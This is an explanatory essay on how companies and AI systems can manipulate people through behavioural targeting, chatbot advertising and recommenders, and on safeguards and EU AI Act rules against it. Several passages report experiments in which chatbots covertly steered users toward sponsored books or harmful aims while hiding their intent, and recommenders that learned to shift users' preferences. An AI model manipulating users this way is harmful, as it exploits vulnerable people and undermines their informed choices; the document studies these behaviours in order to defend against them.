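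The models classified the man as a high-value customer, but never as risky enough for the company to stop marketing to him. This was because the company had set the financial thresholds so high that someone with his modest income couldn't reach them, even when gambling all the money he could get. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be those most at risk. This resembles the list of distressed borrowers that a causal forest could produce for a lender, although a propensity model doesn't estimate treatment effects.

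In April 2026 the Court of Appeal set that ruling aside and sent the case back (*RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd*, 2026). The judges held that consent depends on what a customer did and the circumstances in which he did it, so it didn't matter whether addiction had impaired the claimant's judgement. They also rejected the findings that the company had used cookies to send him personalised marketing and that its profiling was necessarily unlawful.

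The man says that the marketing made him gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have. Nobody can observe a treatment effect on one person. Sky Betting, unlike him, could estimate the average effect on customers like him by withholding its marketing from a random group of them.

### What lawsuits revealed about Meta

Lawsuits in the United States have made public many internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *Testimony of Rachel Lanier* (Lanier, 2026) gave the Senate a selection from a case in which Lanier had helped win a jury verdict against Meta and Google. The documents show that Meta studied who was susceptible, although lawyers choose exhibits that help their clients. An undated diagram describes a cycle in which social media use harms mental health and poor mental health leads to more unhealthy use. It lists adolescents, females, people with mental health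 problems and people on low incomes as most at risk. A 2018 presentation reports that people who joined Facebook at 11 had almost four times the long-term retention of people who joined at 20.

The retention figure is a correlation. Children who join at 11 may be unusually sociable or have friends who are already there, so persuading another child to join early might not have the same result. Meta still learned from the figure whom it would be profitable to attract.

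What Meta did with the knowledge is less clear. In an internal chat from October 2023, an employee wrote that, for teenagers as for everyone else, the main algorithm was "literally just mathematically optimizing for vpvs and sessions" (roughly, posts viewed and visits to the app). So the algorithm may never have used the diagram or anything like it. It could still exploit the people the diagram describes, because a program optimized for visits will show a susceptible teenager whatever brings her back.

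Other documents and testimony concern deliberate choices about how to influence users. In February 2020, Meta's growth team wanted to test sign-up screens that used colour to steer people towards answering yes to "Are you 13?". Senior managers were advised to refuse because the designs were "too far from neutral". According to the Los Angeles Times' *What Meta's $17-billion settlement revealed about the harms of social media* (2026), a former data scientist testified in another case that managers forbade his team to make safety settings the default for teenagers because they feared teenagers would spend less time on the app. If he is right, Meta expected the default to have a strong effect on how much teenagers used the app, and kept the one that raised use.

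A New Mexico jury found in March 2026 that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health, according to CityNews' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). The judge added to the penalty in August, and Meta said it would appeal. The case that produced the data scientist's testimony ended without a verdict later that month, when Meta settled with 47 states, as PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports. The New Mexico verdict covers harm and what Meta knew about it, but doesn't distinguish harm caused by modelling users from harm that any absorbing app might cause by putting users in contact with strangers.

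### Advertising that draws on chatbot conversations

People tell chatbots things that Facebook had to infer from their likes. Brian Jay Tang and Kang Shin, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, describe in Inside Retail how companies have begun to use this information. Microsoft started showing ads in its chatbot in 2023, and Google has experimented with them. Meta now chooses ads on Facebook and Instagram partly based on people's conversations with its AI tools. The newsletter thezvi noted in *AI #152* that OpenAI chose the free and cheap versions of ChatGPT for its ads and promised that advertising would not change the chatbot's replies.

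Meta uses conversations to help select ads that appear elsewhere and look like ads. A chatbot that worked the product into its advice would influence people less visibly. Tang and Shin built one to test whether people would notice. They gave 179 people everyday tasks and one of three chatbots: an ordinary one, one with hidden ads and one with labelled ads. Someone who asked for a diet plan might be recommended a particular calorie-counting app. Half of the people who saw labelled ads said they hadn't noticed any advertising. The ads made the chatbot 3 to 4 percent worse at many tasks, but many participants preferred the answers with ads and found them friendlier.

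That was a small experiment with a purpose-built chatbot. It makes hidden advertising look feasible but isn't evidence that any company does it. For the ads that companies do show, it would be useful to know how much more people buy when a conversation has informed the choice of ad. The companies have the data to work this out.

### Strong effects in trials, little sign of them outside

Chatbots shifted political opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale in the large British trials. In another study, conversations with an AI during campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland changed people's candidate preferences more than traditional video ads do. If such effects carried over to ordinary life, they might be visible in elections or opinion polls by now, but researchers have detected little. Karthik Tadepalli and Felix Simon both raised this puzzle in late 2026. In *AI is a worryingly-good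 persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

Some arithmetic shows how both observations can be true. The average effect on a population is roughly

$$\Delta = a \times \tau \times s$$

where $a$ is the share of people who have the conversation, $\tau$ the effect on them and $s$ the share of that effect that lasts. Suppose 1 percent of voters talk to a campaign's chatbot and it moves them by 10 points. If 15 percent of the effect survives, as in the trial that contacted people again months later, the average voter has moved by 0.015 points.

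A low $a$ could mean that few people will listen unless they are paid, as the trial participants were. The trials can't measure this reluctance because everyone in them agreed to take part.

Getting people's attention is also expensive. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a language model persuades a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. With $1 million, a campaign would persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. This advantage is much smaller than one would expect when a model can generate arguments for almost no money, which suggests that most of the money is spent on reaching people.

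The same reasoning is less reassuring about the companies that run chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people consult chatbots every day, so these companies already have the attention that a campaign must buy.

Voters also hear competing messages from both parties, their families and the news, whereas a trial usually has one persuader. If two campaigns used equally good chatbots, each could move many voters and the result could stay the same. This is plausible, but the trials provide little evidence for it because they rarely test persuaders against each other.

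Fading has the most direct support because researchers have measured it. It explains why opinions might drift back before an election, but it doesn't protect a customer who has already acted, such as a borrower who regrets a midnight loan in the morning but still owes the money.

Poor detection could account for the rest of the puzzle. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations, a researcher needs about

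$$n = \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each of two randomly assigned groups. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the shift of 0.015 points in the example is 0.0006 standard deviations, and she would need about 44 million people per group. She could manage with far fewer if she knew who had talked to the chatbot, but usually only the campaign or the company knows that.

The evidence so far favours scarce attention and fading effects as explanations for why political persuasion by outsiders has had little visible influence. Neither explanation is strong for a company that talks to its own users every day and wants them to buy something. In that case, the lack of visible influence may only mean that nobody outside the company has been able to look for it.

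### What outsiders can't observe

Outside researchers can rarely run the experiments that would settle such questions. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* points out that large experiments require close collaboration with private companies, whose other goals may limit the design. For example, a company that wants all its users to have the same experience may refuse to create large enough treatment groups.

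*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* proposes instrumental variables regression as a partial substitute, using an outside event in place of an experimenter's random assignment. For instance, rain in one city may make people there post gloomier messages. If their friends in dry cities then become gloomier too, the messages are probably the cause, because the rain can't have affected those friends directly. The method needs an event that changes what people see and affects them in no other way. A recommender that picks posts to suit each user's mood provides no such event, because the mood influences both what the user sees and how she behaves.

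Without an experiment or a lucky event, outsiders have only correlations. The Los Angeles Times reports that in an internal chat from July 2023, a director of product design at Instagram noted that children were more than twice as likely as adults to be served dangerous content. The algorithm may have recommended it to children more, or children may have looked for it more often. He was complaining that lawyers had removed such figures from a presentation to executives, so even a court that obtains a company's documents may find the most useful numbers missing.

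The people influenced are also a poor source of evidence. The High Court judge accepted that the gambler was "genuinely astounded" to learn that Sky Betting had been basing marketing on his own behaviour. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) adds that journalists and watchdogs can expose a dishonest public campaign, but only the user sees what a chatbot tells her. She can't compare it with what the chatbot would have said if it hadn't been trying to influence her.

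The lack of detected influence is therefore reassuring only to the extent that someone was likely to detect it. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that a chatbot company secretly steers its users' purchases. If outsiders would have had a 90 percent chance of noticing but have noticed nothing, she should lower her estimate to 9 percent. If they would have had only a 20 percent chance, she should lower it to 44 percent. An election campaign watched by thousands of journalists and opponents is probably closer to the first case, and private conversations with a chatbot are closer to the second.

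## Safeguards built into the model, its objective and its access

Outsiders can rarely observe how a company influences its users, so much depends on the limits that engineers build into the system beforehand. Engineers can restrict the data a model learns from, the objective of the program that uses it, how that program interacts with people, and who can use the model.

### Leaving out traits that mark vulnerability

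A lender that deletes the column "behind on rent" from its records can still use other columns in its place to select customers. Suppose that 2,000 of the lender's 10,000 customers are in financial distress. Of these, 70 percent overdrew their account last month and 60 percent usually open the app late at night. Among the other 8,000, the figures are 15 and 20 percent. Within each group, the two habits are unrelated. A midnight offer raises borrowing by 8 percentage points among customers in distress and by 1 point among the rest.

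| What the records show | In distress | Not in distress | Share in distress | Average effect of a midnight offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdraft and late-night use | 840 | 240 | 78% | 6.4 points |
| One of the two | 920 | 2,320 | 28% | 3.0 points |
| Neither | 240 | 5,440 | 4% | 1.3 points |

A causal forest given only these two habits would rank the people in the top row first, and 78 percent of them are in distress. A list based on overdrafts alone would have had 54 percent in distress, and adding more columns that correlate with distress could raise the share above 78 percent.

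Facebook tried this safeguard on a large scale. After civil rights groups sued over housing ads, it agreed in 2019 to change a tool that takes an advertiser's list of people and finds similar users. For housing, credit and job ads, the new version ignored age, gender, postcode and several other profile fields. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) tested both versions with lists made from public voter records. When the list contained only women, the ad's audience was 96.1 percent women with the old version and 91.2 percent with the new one. A list with equal numbers of men and women led the old version to an audience of about 70 percent men, so the women-only result wasn't simply due to women being more likely to see the ad. The researchers don't think Facebook built the tool incorrectly. People's online behaviour reveals their gender well enough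 that the tool didn't need the gender field.

Advertisers can also choose substitutes deliberately. In January 2022 Facebook removed targeting options related to politics, race, religion and other sensitive topics. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) examined political ads from the five weeks before the 2022 midterm elections. Advertisers spent $3.7 million on ads that excluded people interested in the musician Kid Rock, whose audience leans white and Republican, and $1.2 million on ads aimed at people interested in The Shade Room, a celebrity news company with a mostly Black audience. A substitute can work even if it is wrong. Facebook listed many Black users as fans of the film *The Breakfast Club*, probably because it confused the film with a radio show of the same name, but advertisers could still use the label to reach them. No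 interest was a perfect substitute, and the partisan lean of an interest's audience explained only about a fifth of the variation in which party spent more on it, so advertisers evidently had other reasons for many of their choices.

Deleting a trait also makes harm harder to notice. A lender with no record of who is behind on rent can't check how many of those people are on its list or follow a rule against sending them midnight offers. It would do better to keep that record for those two purposes and stop the targeting program from using it for anything else.

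### Targeting only people who benefit

Engineers can also make the customer's own benefit a condition of contacting her. Let $\tau_L(x)$ be the average effect of an offer on the lender's earnings from customers with characteristics $x$, and $\tau_B(x)$ its average effect on those customers' welfare. If $\pi(x)$ is 1 for people who get the offer and 0 for the rest, the program has to solve

$$\max_\pi \; E[\pi(X)\,\tau_L(X)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tau_B(x) \ge 0 \;\text{ wherever }\; \pi(x) = 1$$

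In the earlier loan example, offers led to 20 extra loans in group A and 150 in group B, each of which earned the lender $200 and cost the borrower $500. If each loan in group A instead left the borrower $100 better off by replacing a costlier overdraft, the lender would make $34,000 by contacting both groups but only $4,000 if it had to leave out B. Few lenders would give up that $30,000 voluntarily.

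The condition has to hold separately for each kind of customer. If borrowers only had to break even in total, the lender could offset the $2,000 gained in A by contacting 26 people in B, who would each lose an expected $75. Even the stricter condition protects people only on average, since a loan may still hurt some people in A.

The standard of proof the lender has to meet also matters. Effects on welfare are harder to estimate than effects on sales, because the harm can take months to appear. If the lender may contact anyone unless there is clear evidence that the contact harms them, it has a reason to run small studies that show nothing clearly. Requiring clear evidence of benefit would make it drop many helpful messages, and a college under the same rule might have to drop its reminders. A sensible rule would require stronger evidence when the possible harm is larger, so that a loan offer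 needs better evidence than a reminder about a form.

### Giving no credit for changing the person

A news recommender may have no obvious measure of welfare to use as a condition, because people disagree about which opinions a reader ought to have. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. They propose removing the program's incentive to influence opinions, so that engineers don't have to specify which opinions are good.

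They do this by changing how the program earns credit. If $a$ is the action under consideration, $\bar a$ a harmless default action and $R$ the reward, the program gets

$$\text{credit}(a) = E\big[R \mid \text{action } a,\ \text{opinions as they would be after } \bar a\,\big]$$

In the earlier example of a causal influence diagram, a week of angry posts produced 12 clicks, 3 of which came from changing the reader's opinions. Suppose a week of calm posts produces 10 clicks and doesn't change the reader's opinions. A program rewarded for every click would choose the angry posts, because 12 is more than 10. A program with a path-specific objective isn't rewarded for the 3 clicks that came from changing opinions, so it would count only 9 for the angry posts and choose the calm ones.

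Farquhar and colleagues illustrate path-specific objectives with a program whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way. An ordinary program pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. With a path-specific objective, the program calculates its score as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the program takes the short way.

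That last step makes the program flexible, but it also leaves a gap in the protection. A lender's program with this objective would have no incentive to push customers into distress, but it could still send midnight offers to those already in distress. Engineers would need to add another safeguard, such as a requirement that the customer benefits.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulation in which recommenders chose topics for users who became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing how well the recommenders predicted clicks. Preferences still changed, and even random recommendations caused some change. The method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political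 beliefs might be fairly stable, but say proving stability is hard.

The method also needs an estimate of what the reader's opinions would have been after the default action. Experiments alone can't provide that estimate for effects that build up over several steps. Engineers have to simulate the reader, assume a rule for how her opinions develop, or treat her opinions as fixed at their starting point.

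### Penalising changes in preferences

A path-specific objective ignores changes in people, so the program may still cause them by accident. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, go further and make such changes costly to the program. They first train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender that nobody has used yet. They then train the recommender on simulated users to maximise

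$$\sum_t \big[\, x_t \cdot u_t \;+\; x_t \cdot u_0 \;+\; x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{random}} \,\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user picks at time $t$. The three products measure how much she would value it with her current preferences $u_t$, her initial preferences $u_0$, and the preferences she would have developed if she had seen random items, $u_t^{\text{random}}$. A recommender that gives someone a new taste and then satisfies it does well only on the first term.

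Simulated users with certain preferences were more predictable, so a recommender could gain by shifting users toward those preferences. Each score in the table is the total value of the items that users picked.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Considers only the next step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
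| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead scored highest by users' current preferences, but only after changing those preferences so much that its choices would have had no value by the users' original ones. The penalty lowered that score by 30 percent. In the experiments behind this table, the researchers had access to users' true preferences, which no company has, but a recommender trained with a model learned from the records did almost as well. The learned model overestimated how well the recommender without a penalty performed, but it still ranked the recommenders correctly.

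Carroll and colleagues designed these users so that a recommender would benefit from manipulating them, so the results show that the penalty can work but not how much real recommenders need it. The penalty also discourages changes that people would welcome. A reader who discovers an interest in astronomy moves as far from her starting preferences as one who develops a taste for outrage, and the recommender can score better by preventing either change.

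The path-specific objective and the penalty both need a prediction of how a system would change people, which is also what a manipulator wants.

### Who decides which changes are illegitimate

Someone has to decide which changes in a person a system should lose credit for, because mathematics can't settle that. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as off limits but let the recommender build loyalty to the platform, on the grounds that good service earns loyalty. A critic of addictive apps might object to allowing this. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define what an AI should aim for when it can change what people want, and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

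A company that profits from engagement shouldn't decide alone what counts as manipulation, because a lenient definition earns it more money. Asking users afterwards isn't enough either. If a feed has led someone to enjoy outrage, she may well approve of the feed partly for that reason. Consent given beforehand counts for more. A smoker who joins a programme to help her quit is asking it to change what she wants, and a system that couldn't do so would be useless to her. But people can't foresee every change, and children can't judge many of them. The best arrangement is probably for users to authorise changes in advance, within limits set by a body that doesn't profit from the result.

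Gârbacea (2026) defends a similar division in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. She argues that language models should learn each user's preferences, and that the risk of manipulation is manageable if the same safety constraints apply to everyone. Those constraints would have to cover how a system uses its knowledge of a person as well as what it says, since a midnight loan offer can be harmful even when its wording is unobjectionable.

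### Separating the adviser from the sponsor

Once a system is dealing with customers, a company can keep the part that gives advice separate from the part that earns money from sponsors. The best evidence on what this might achieve comes from a Princeton University experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, a fifth of which had been randomly marked as sponsored. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models of early 2026. Some chatbots only listed sponsored books first, while others had instructions to persuade people to choose them.

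The last column of the table measures detection as the share of the books people named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed nothing count as zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuaded | 61.2% | 17.9% |
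| Chatbot that persuaded, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuaded and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone who chose at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. Moving from the search page to a chatbot made little difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade added 34 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues propose separating recommendation from commercial goals but didn't test this. The chatbot that only listed sponsored books first comes close, because it described all the books in neutral terms. If a separated system worked as well as that chatbot, it would remove most of the sponsors' influence.

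It is less clear how much the persuasion harmed anyone. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those persuaded by a chatbot kept theirs about as often as the others did. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points, compared with 1 point among people who had used the search page. The stakes were also low, since a dull book does its reader far less harm than a bad loan, which can lead a borrower to lose her home.

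The chatbots promoted sponsored books partly through how they treated the others. They wrote 67 fewer words about an ordinary book than about a sponsored one, and attached warnings and reservations to ordinary books far more often. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot used these tactics more, although the researchers didn't vary the tactics separately. An auditor who checks only whether a chatbot's praise is true could therefore miss much of how it persuades.

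Users can partly counter a chatbot's bias toward sponsored products by asking for a table of the options. In an earlier test, most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much when their operator gently encouraged it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on that test and reports that a short request from the user cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table may help because it gives every option the same space. But users have to know to ask for one, and an operator could instruct its chatbot to fill in the table selectively.

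*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for ads in chatbot answers, describes a design that leaves the answer unchanged and adds the ad as a separate component. Advertising can still influence the answers if the company chooses between versions of the chatbot by how much ad revenue each brings in. The chatbot might then learn to turn conversations towards products, even if its input never includes an ad. To prevent that, the company would have to exclude ad revenue from the chatbot's training and from decisions about which version to release.

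### Labels, warnings and tools that expose tactics

Labels are easier to implement than separation, but the evidence that they work is weak. In the Princeton experiment, the share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the label and warning, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The estimate is compatible with anything from no benefit to a fall of about 12 points. The researchers also recruited the people who saw labels about two weeks after the people who didn't, so the two groups may have differed slightly.

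Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested whether warnings make personalised political ads less persuasive. They showed real Facebook ads to 1,767 people in three studies. Some ads suited the reader's personality, and half of those came with a pop-up that said so. People found the matching ads more persuasive, and the pop-up made no meaningful difference. Each study had a better than 90 percent chance of detecting a reduction as small as 5 percent. The researchers measured how persuasive people found the ads, not whether the ads changed anyone's mind. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* reports a more active approach, which taught people about their own personality before they saw the ads. They became better at recognising ads aimed at them, but the study didn't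 measure whether the ads persuaded them less.

More specific information may work better. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim, such as steering someone towards risky investments. About half of them had a tool that warned after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on tagged each manipulative reply. They could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic behind it and the hidden aim it might serve. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for people without the tool.

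That is a reduction of 78 percent, but the tool only displayed the tactic and aim that the chatbot had written down before each reply, which wouldn't be available in ordinary use. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its agreement with human judges was barely above chance. Two human judges agreed with each other only moderately. So the tool could work if a company is willing to disclose its chatbot's tactics and aims, but nobody could yet rely on it if the company refused.

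The study also can't show which part of the tool helped. Learning that a financial adviser wants you to take risks might be enough to help, whatever tactics the adviser uses. Every chatbot in the study was manipulative, so we don't know whether the tool would also make people reject good advice from an honest chatbot that it flagged by mistake.

Even imperfect detection may limit manipulation indirectly, because concealing persuasion makes it less effective. The Princeton chatbots that concealed their intent kept only about 40 percent of the gain from persuasion. If the risk of exposure forces companies to be subtle, they will influence fewer people, but the remaining influence will be harder to detect.

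### Holding out a random group to measure harm

An auditor can find out whether a system hurts people without identifying its tactics. She can have the company exclude a random group of customers from its targeting and compare their outcomes with everyone else's. This puts nobody at extra risk, because it only withholds offers the company would otherwise have sent.

The auditor should look at subgroups, because an average can hide serious harm. Suppose a fifth of a lender's customers are distressed, and its offers raise the share of them who miss a rent payment from 30 to 34 percent. Among the other customers, the share falls from 5 to 4.5 percent, because a loan sometimes covers a short gap. The overall rate rises from 10 to 10.4 percent, which looks harmless. The average effect is also harder to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the auditor would need about 90,000 customers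 with offers and as many without. For the effect on distressed customers, about 2,100 distressed customers in each group would be enough.

To do this, she has to know who is in distress, which is another reason for the lender to keep that information. She should also name the subgroups and outcomes in advance, because testing 20 unrelated subgroups at the usual 5 percent significance level gives a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A company that picks its own outcomes can hide harm by reporting customer satisfaction after a week instead of missed rent after three months.

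A program that learns continuously may become harmful after it passes an audit, so the company should always exclude a random group of customers from targeting and replace the group's members now and then. Comparing this group with targeted customers can still miss harm that spreads between them, for example when someone in the excluded group borrows money from a relative who took a loan.

Holdouts complement the other kind of audit that Salvi and colleagues recommend, which examines a chatbot's instructions and behaviour. Reading the instructions would have exposed the Princeton chatbots, but it wouldn't expose a program that had learned, by maximising sales, to exploit distressed customers, because nobody would have written an instruction to do so.

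### Limiting access to data and models

The remaining safeguard is to keep behavioural data and models away from people who would use them to manipulate others. A company can store fewer records of behaviour or delete them sooner, which makes it harder to estimate who responds to what. Researchers can keep a behaviour model private, or its owner can let others query it while checking their identities and logging their queries.

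These limits do least to restrain the most influential companies, because a large platform has its own records, can run its own trials and already reaches its users every day. Even a small company can often collect the data it needs. Li and Yin steered people with false explanations using behaviour models that each required data from no more than 80 participants. Access limits matter more for someone who can reach many people but can't easily experiment on them, such as a fraudster with a stolen list of phone numbers.

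Restricting access mainly hinders people who want to help or to investigate. Health researchers use the same kind of model to find out which patients benefit from monitoring at home, or which message might help a smoker quit. Singh could compare methods for finding persuadable customers only because an advertising company had released its data. Both studies of Facebook's targeting relied on public voter records, and the one on political ads also needed Facebook's public archive of those ads. A broad limit on behavioural data could have stopped these audits while letting Facebook keep all the data it had.

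Restricting access is most justified for records and models that link identifiable people to their responses to particular messages. These help a manipulator choose targets, and researchers can often work with them in a secure setting or publish only averages. General models of human choice, such as Centaur, are less helpful for choosing targets and are useful to many scientists. Withholding them would also achieve less, because ordinary open language models can already rank messages by their likely effect.

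Letting people question the model without downloading it is a reasonable compromise, but the owner may not be able to tell a health agency's request from a manipulator's, as the misuse tests of simulated respondents suggested. A patient user can also spread suspicious questions over many accounts, or use the answers to train a copy of the model. The owner can at least cut off a user or tighten the rules after discovering misuse. Nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it, so researchers should test how much a model adds to a manipulator's abilities before releasing it.

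## Laws, company rules and research ethics

A lender that earns most of its profit from distressed customers has little reason to adopt such safeguards unless the law requires them. A law can limit what the lender knows, by restricting the data it collects and the models it builds, or what the lender does with that knowledge. European law does some of both, but its main ban on manipulative AI applies almost entirely to what companies do.

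### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain AI practices since 2 February 2025. Two of its bans, in points (a) and (b), concern manipulation. A company breaks one of them only if it sells, supplies or uses an AI system that meets every condition in the relevant column:

| Condition | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
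| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts it, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorts it |
| Result | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |

The fine can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets each condition, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

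Subliminal techniques include images too brief to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances that make a person easier to influence, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. Philosophers disagree about whether people can be manipulated knowingly or unintentionally. Under the guidelines, a technique can be manipulative even if people are aware of it, as long as they can't control or resist its effect, so telling a customer why her offer came at midnight wouldn't necessarily make it lawful. A technique can also be manipulative without anyone intending it, and the guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues for the possibility that a system learns such techniques from its training data. The guidelines exempt merely incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions.

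The Commission bases its test for distortion on consumer law, under which a regulator has to show only that a practice is likely to change an average person's decision. If a system tailors its influence so closely that its effect on an average person is not a useful measure, the regulator may consider its effect on particular individuals.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The guidelines give the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban does not cover it because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. Susser and colleagues would still call this manipulation, so the Act permits some influence that they consider wrong.

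### The midnight offer under Article 5

If the lender's program has learned to send midnight offers to customers who are behind on rent, point (b) fits best. The European Commission counts even temporary over-indebtedness as a specific economic situation. One of its examples is an algorithm that advertises predatory financial products to people in low-income postcodes who are in dire financial trouble.

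The program may have had data only on overdrafts and late-night use of the app, not on who was behind on rent, but that probably wouldn't protect the lender. Under the guidelines, using closely correlated substitutes such as postcodes counts as targeting, while using broad characteristics such as phone model does not. In the earlier example, 78 percent of customers with both habits were in distress, compared with 20 percent of all customers, so the two habits together are more like a postcode than a phone model.

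The lender's trial would provide much of the evidence of distortion, because it measures how much a midnight offer raises borrowing among distressed customers. Under point (a), a regulator would also have to show that the offer impaired customers' ability to decide. Increased borrowing alone wouldn't prove this, since a lower interest rate would raise borrowing too. Point (b) doesn't require this proof, because people in the groups it covers are already less able to protect themselves.

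A loss of $500 may be minor for a customer with savings, but it could be significant for someone who then misses another rent payment. The regulator could also consider how many people the lender targeted and whether one loan led to the next.

What the lender knew also matters. According to the guidelines, a system that disadvantages poor people only because of biased training data doesn't automatically exploit them. But a company does exploit them if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause significant harm, and doesn't correct it. This gives lenders a reason not to audit their offers, since an audit may give them the knowledge that makes them liable. The Act weakens this incentive because it covers effects as well as aims, and regulators can ask what harm the company should have foreseen.

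A debt charity could lawfully use the same model to decide whom to protect. Under the guidelines, even a bank may take a client's economic situation into account if it follows other lending laws and designs the system to support vulnerable clients. If the lender's staff worked out a simple rule from the trial and applied it by hand, they might not be using an AI system, so the rules on AI systems might not apply, even though the same customers would get the same offers.

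### What the research exemption leaves out

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a system on the market or into service. It also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Act therefore allows developers to test manipulative techniques in the laboratory and psychologists to study how people react to deceptive AI.

The exemption for development doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. The lender's midnight trial is such a test, because it sends offers to actual customers, who end up in debt. A company that builds a system and uses it in its own business has also put it into service, so the bans would apply from the first offer. The Act's separate rules for real-world tests require participants' free and informed consent. The exemption for science wouldn't cover the trial either, because the lender is running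 it to sell loans.

If the lender questioned simulated customers to learn how to influence real ones, this research would probably remain exempt from the Act until the lender used the results. The Act therefore hardly restricts learning how to influence people, as long as nobody is influenced in the process. Data protection law still applies to any personal records the lender uses, and the European Commission expects researchers to follow recognised ethical standards even when the Act doesn't apply.

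### Cohen's criticism and the final text

Cohen argued in 2023 that the ban missed the most dangerous features of manipulative AI. A human manipulator may know one victim well, but a machine can search for the weak moments of millions of people and adapt to their reactions without a break. Each person also sees different messages, so the public can't discuss the trick and learn to avoid it, as it has with prices that end in 99 cents.

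Cohen was writing about the Commission's draft, which banned subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Both bans applied only to physical or psychological harm. Cohen objected that subliminal techniques can't be clearly separated from others, because what people notice varies with their tiredness, age and attention. For example, an airline's website can hide the free option in small print that anyone could read but few do. She also objected that the draft treated everyone outside the listed groups as able to look after themselves, and that it ignored harm to society, such as the damage to democracy from widespread manipulation of voters.

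The prohibition in the final text of the EU AI Act covers manipulative and deceptive techniques that aren't subliminal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that it applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. The prohibition now covers financial harm too. Harm to society can add to the case against a system, though the guidelines still call for significant effects on people.

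Her criticism of group-level vulnerability is still partly valid. The final text added social and economic situations, but the European Commission interprets these as membership of a disadvantaged group, and excludes states anyone might experience, such as loneliness. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, another critique of the draft, proposed counting any psychological difference as a vulnerability if someone measured and exploited it, but legislators didn't adopt this broader test.

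Point (b) doesn't protect a customer with a steady income whom a model has identified as unusually impulsive after midnight. Point (a) could, because the guidelines give messages tailored to an individual's vulnerabilities as an example of manipulation. But a regulator would have to show that the offer appreciably impaired her judgement, and the Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. The Act now covers the danger Cohen described, but it is hardest to enforce against the most personal manipulation.

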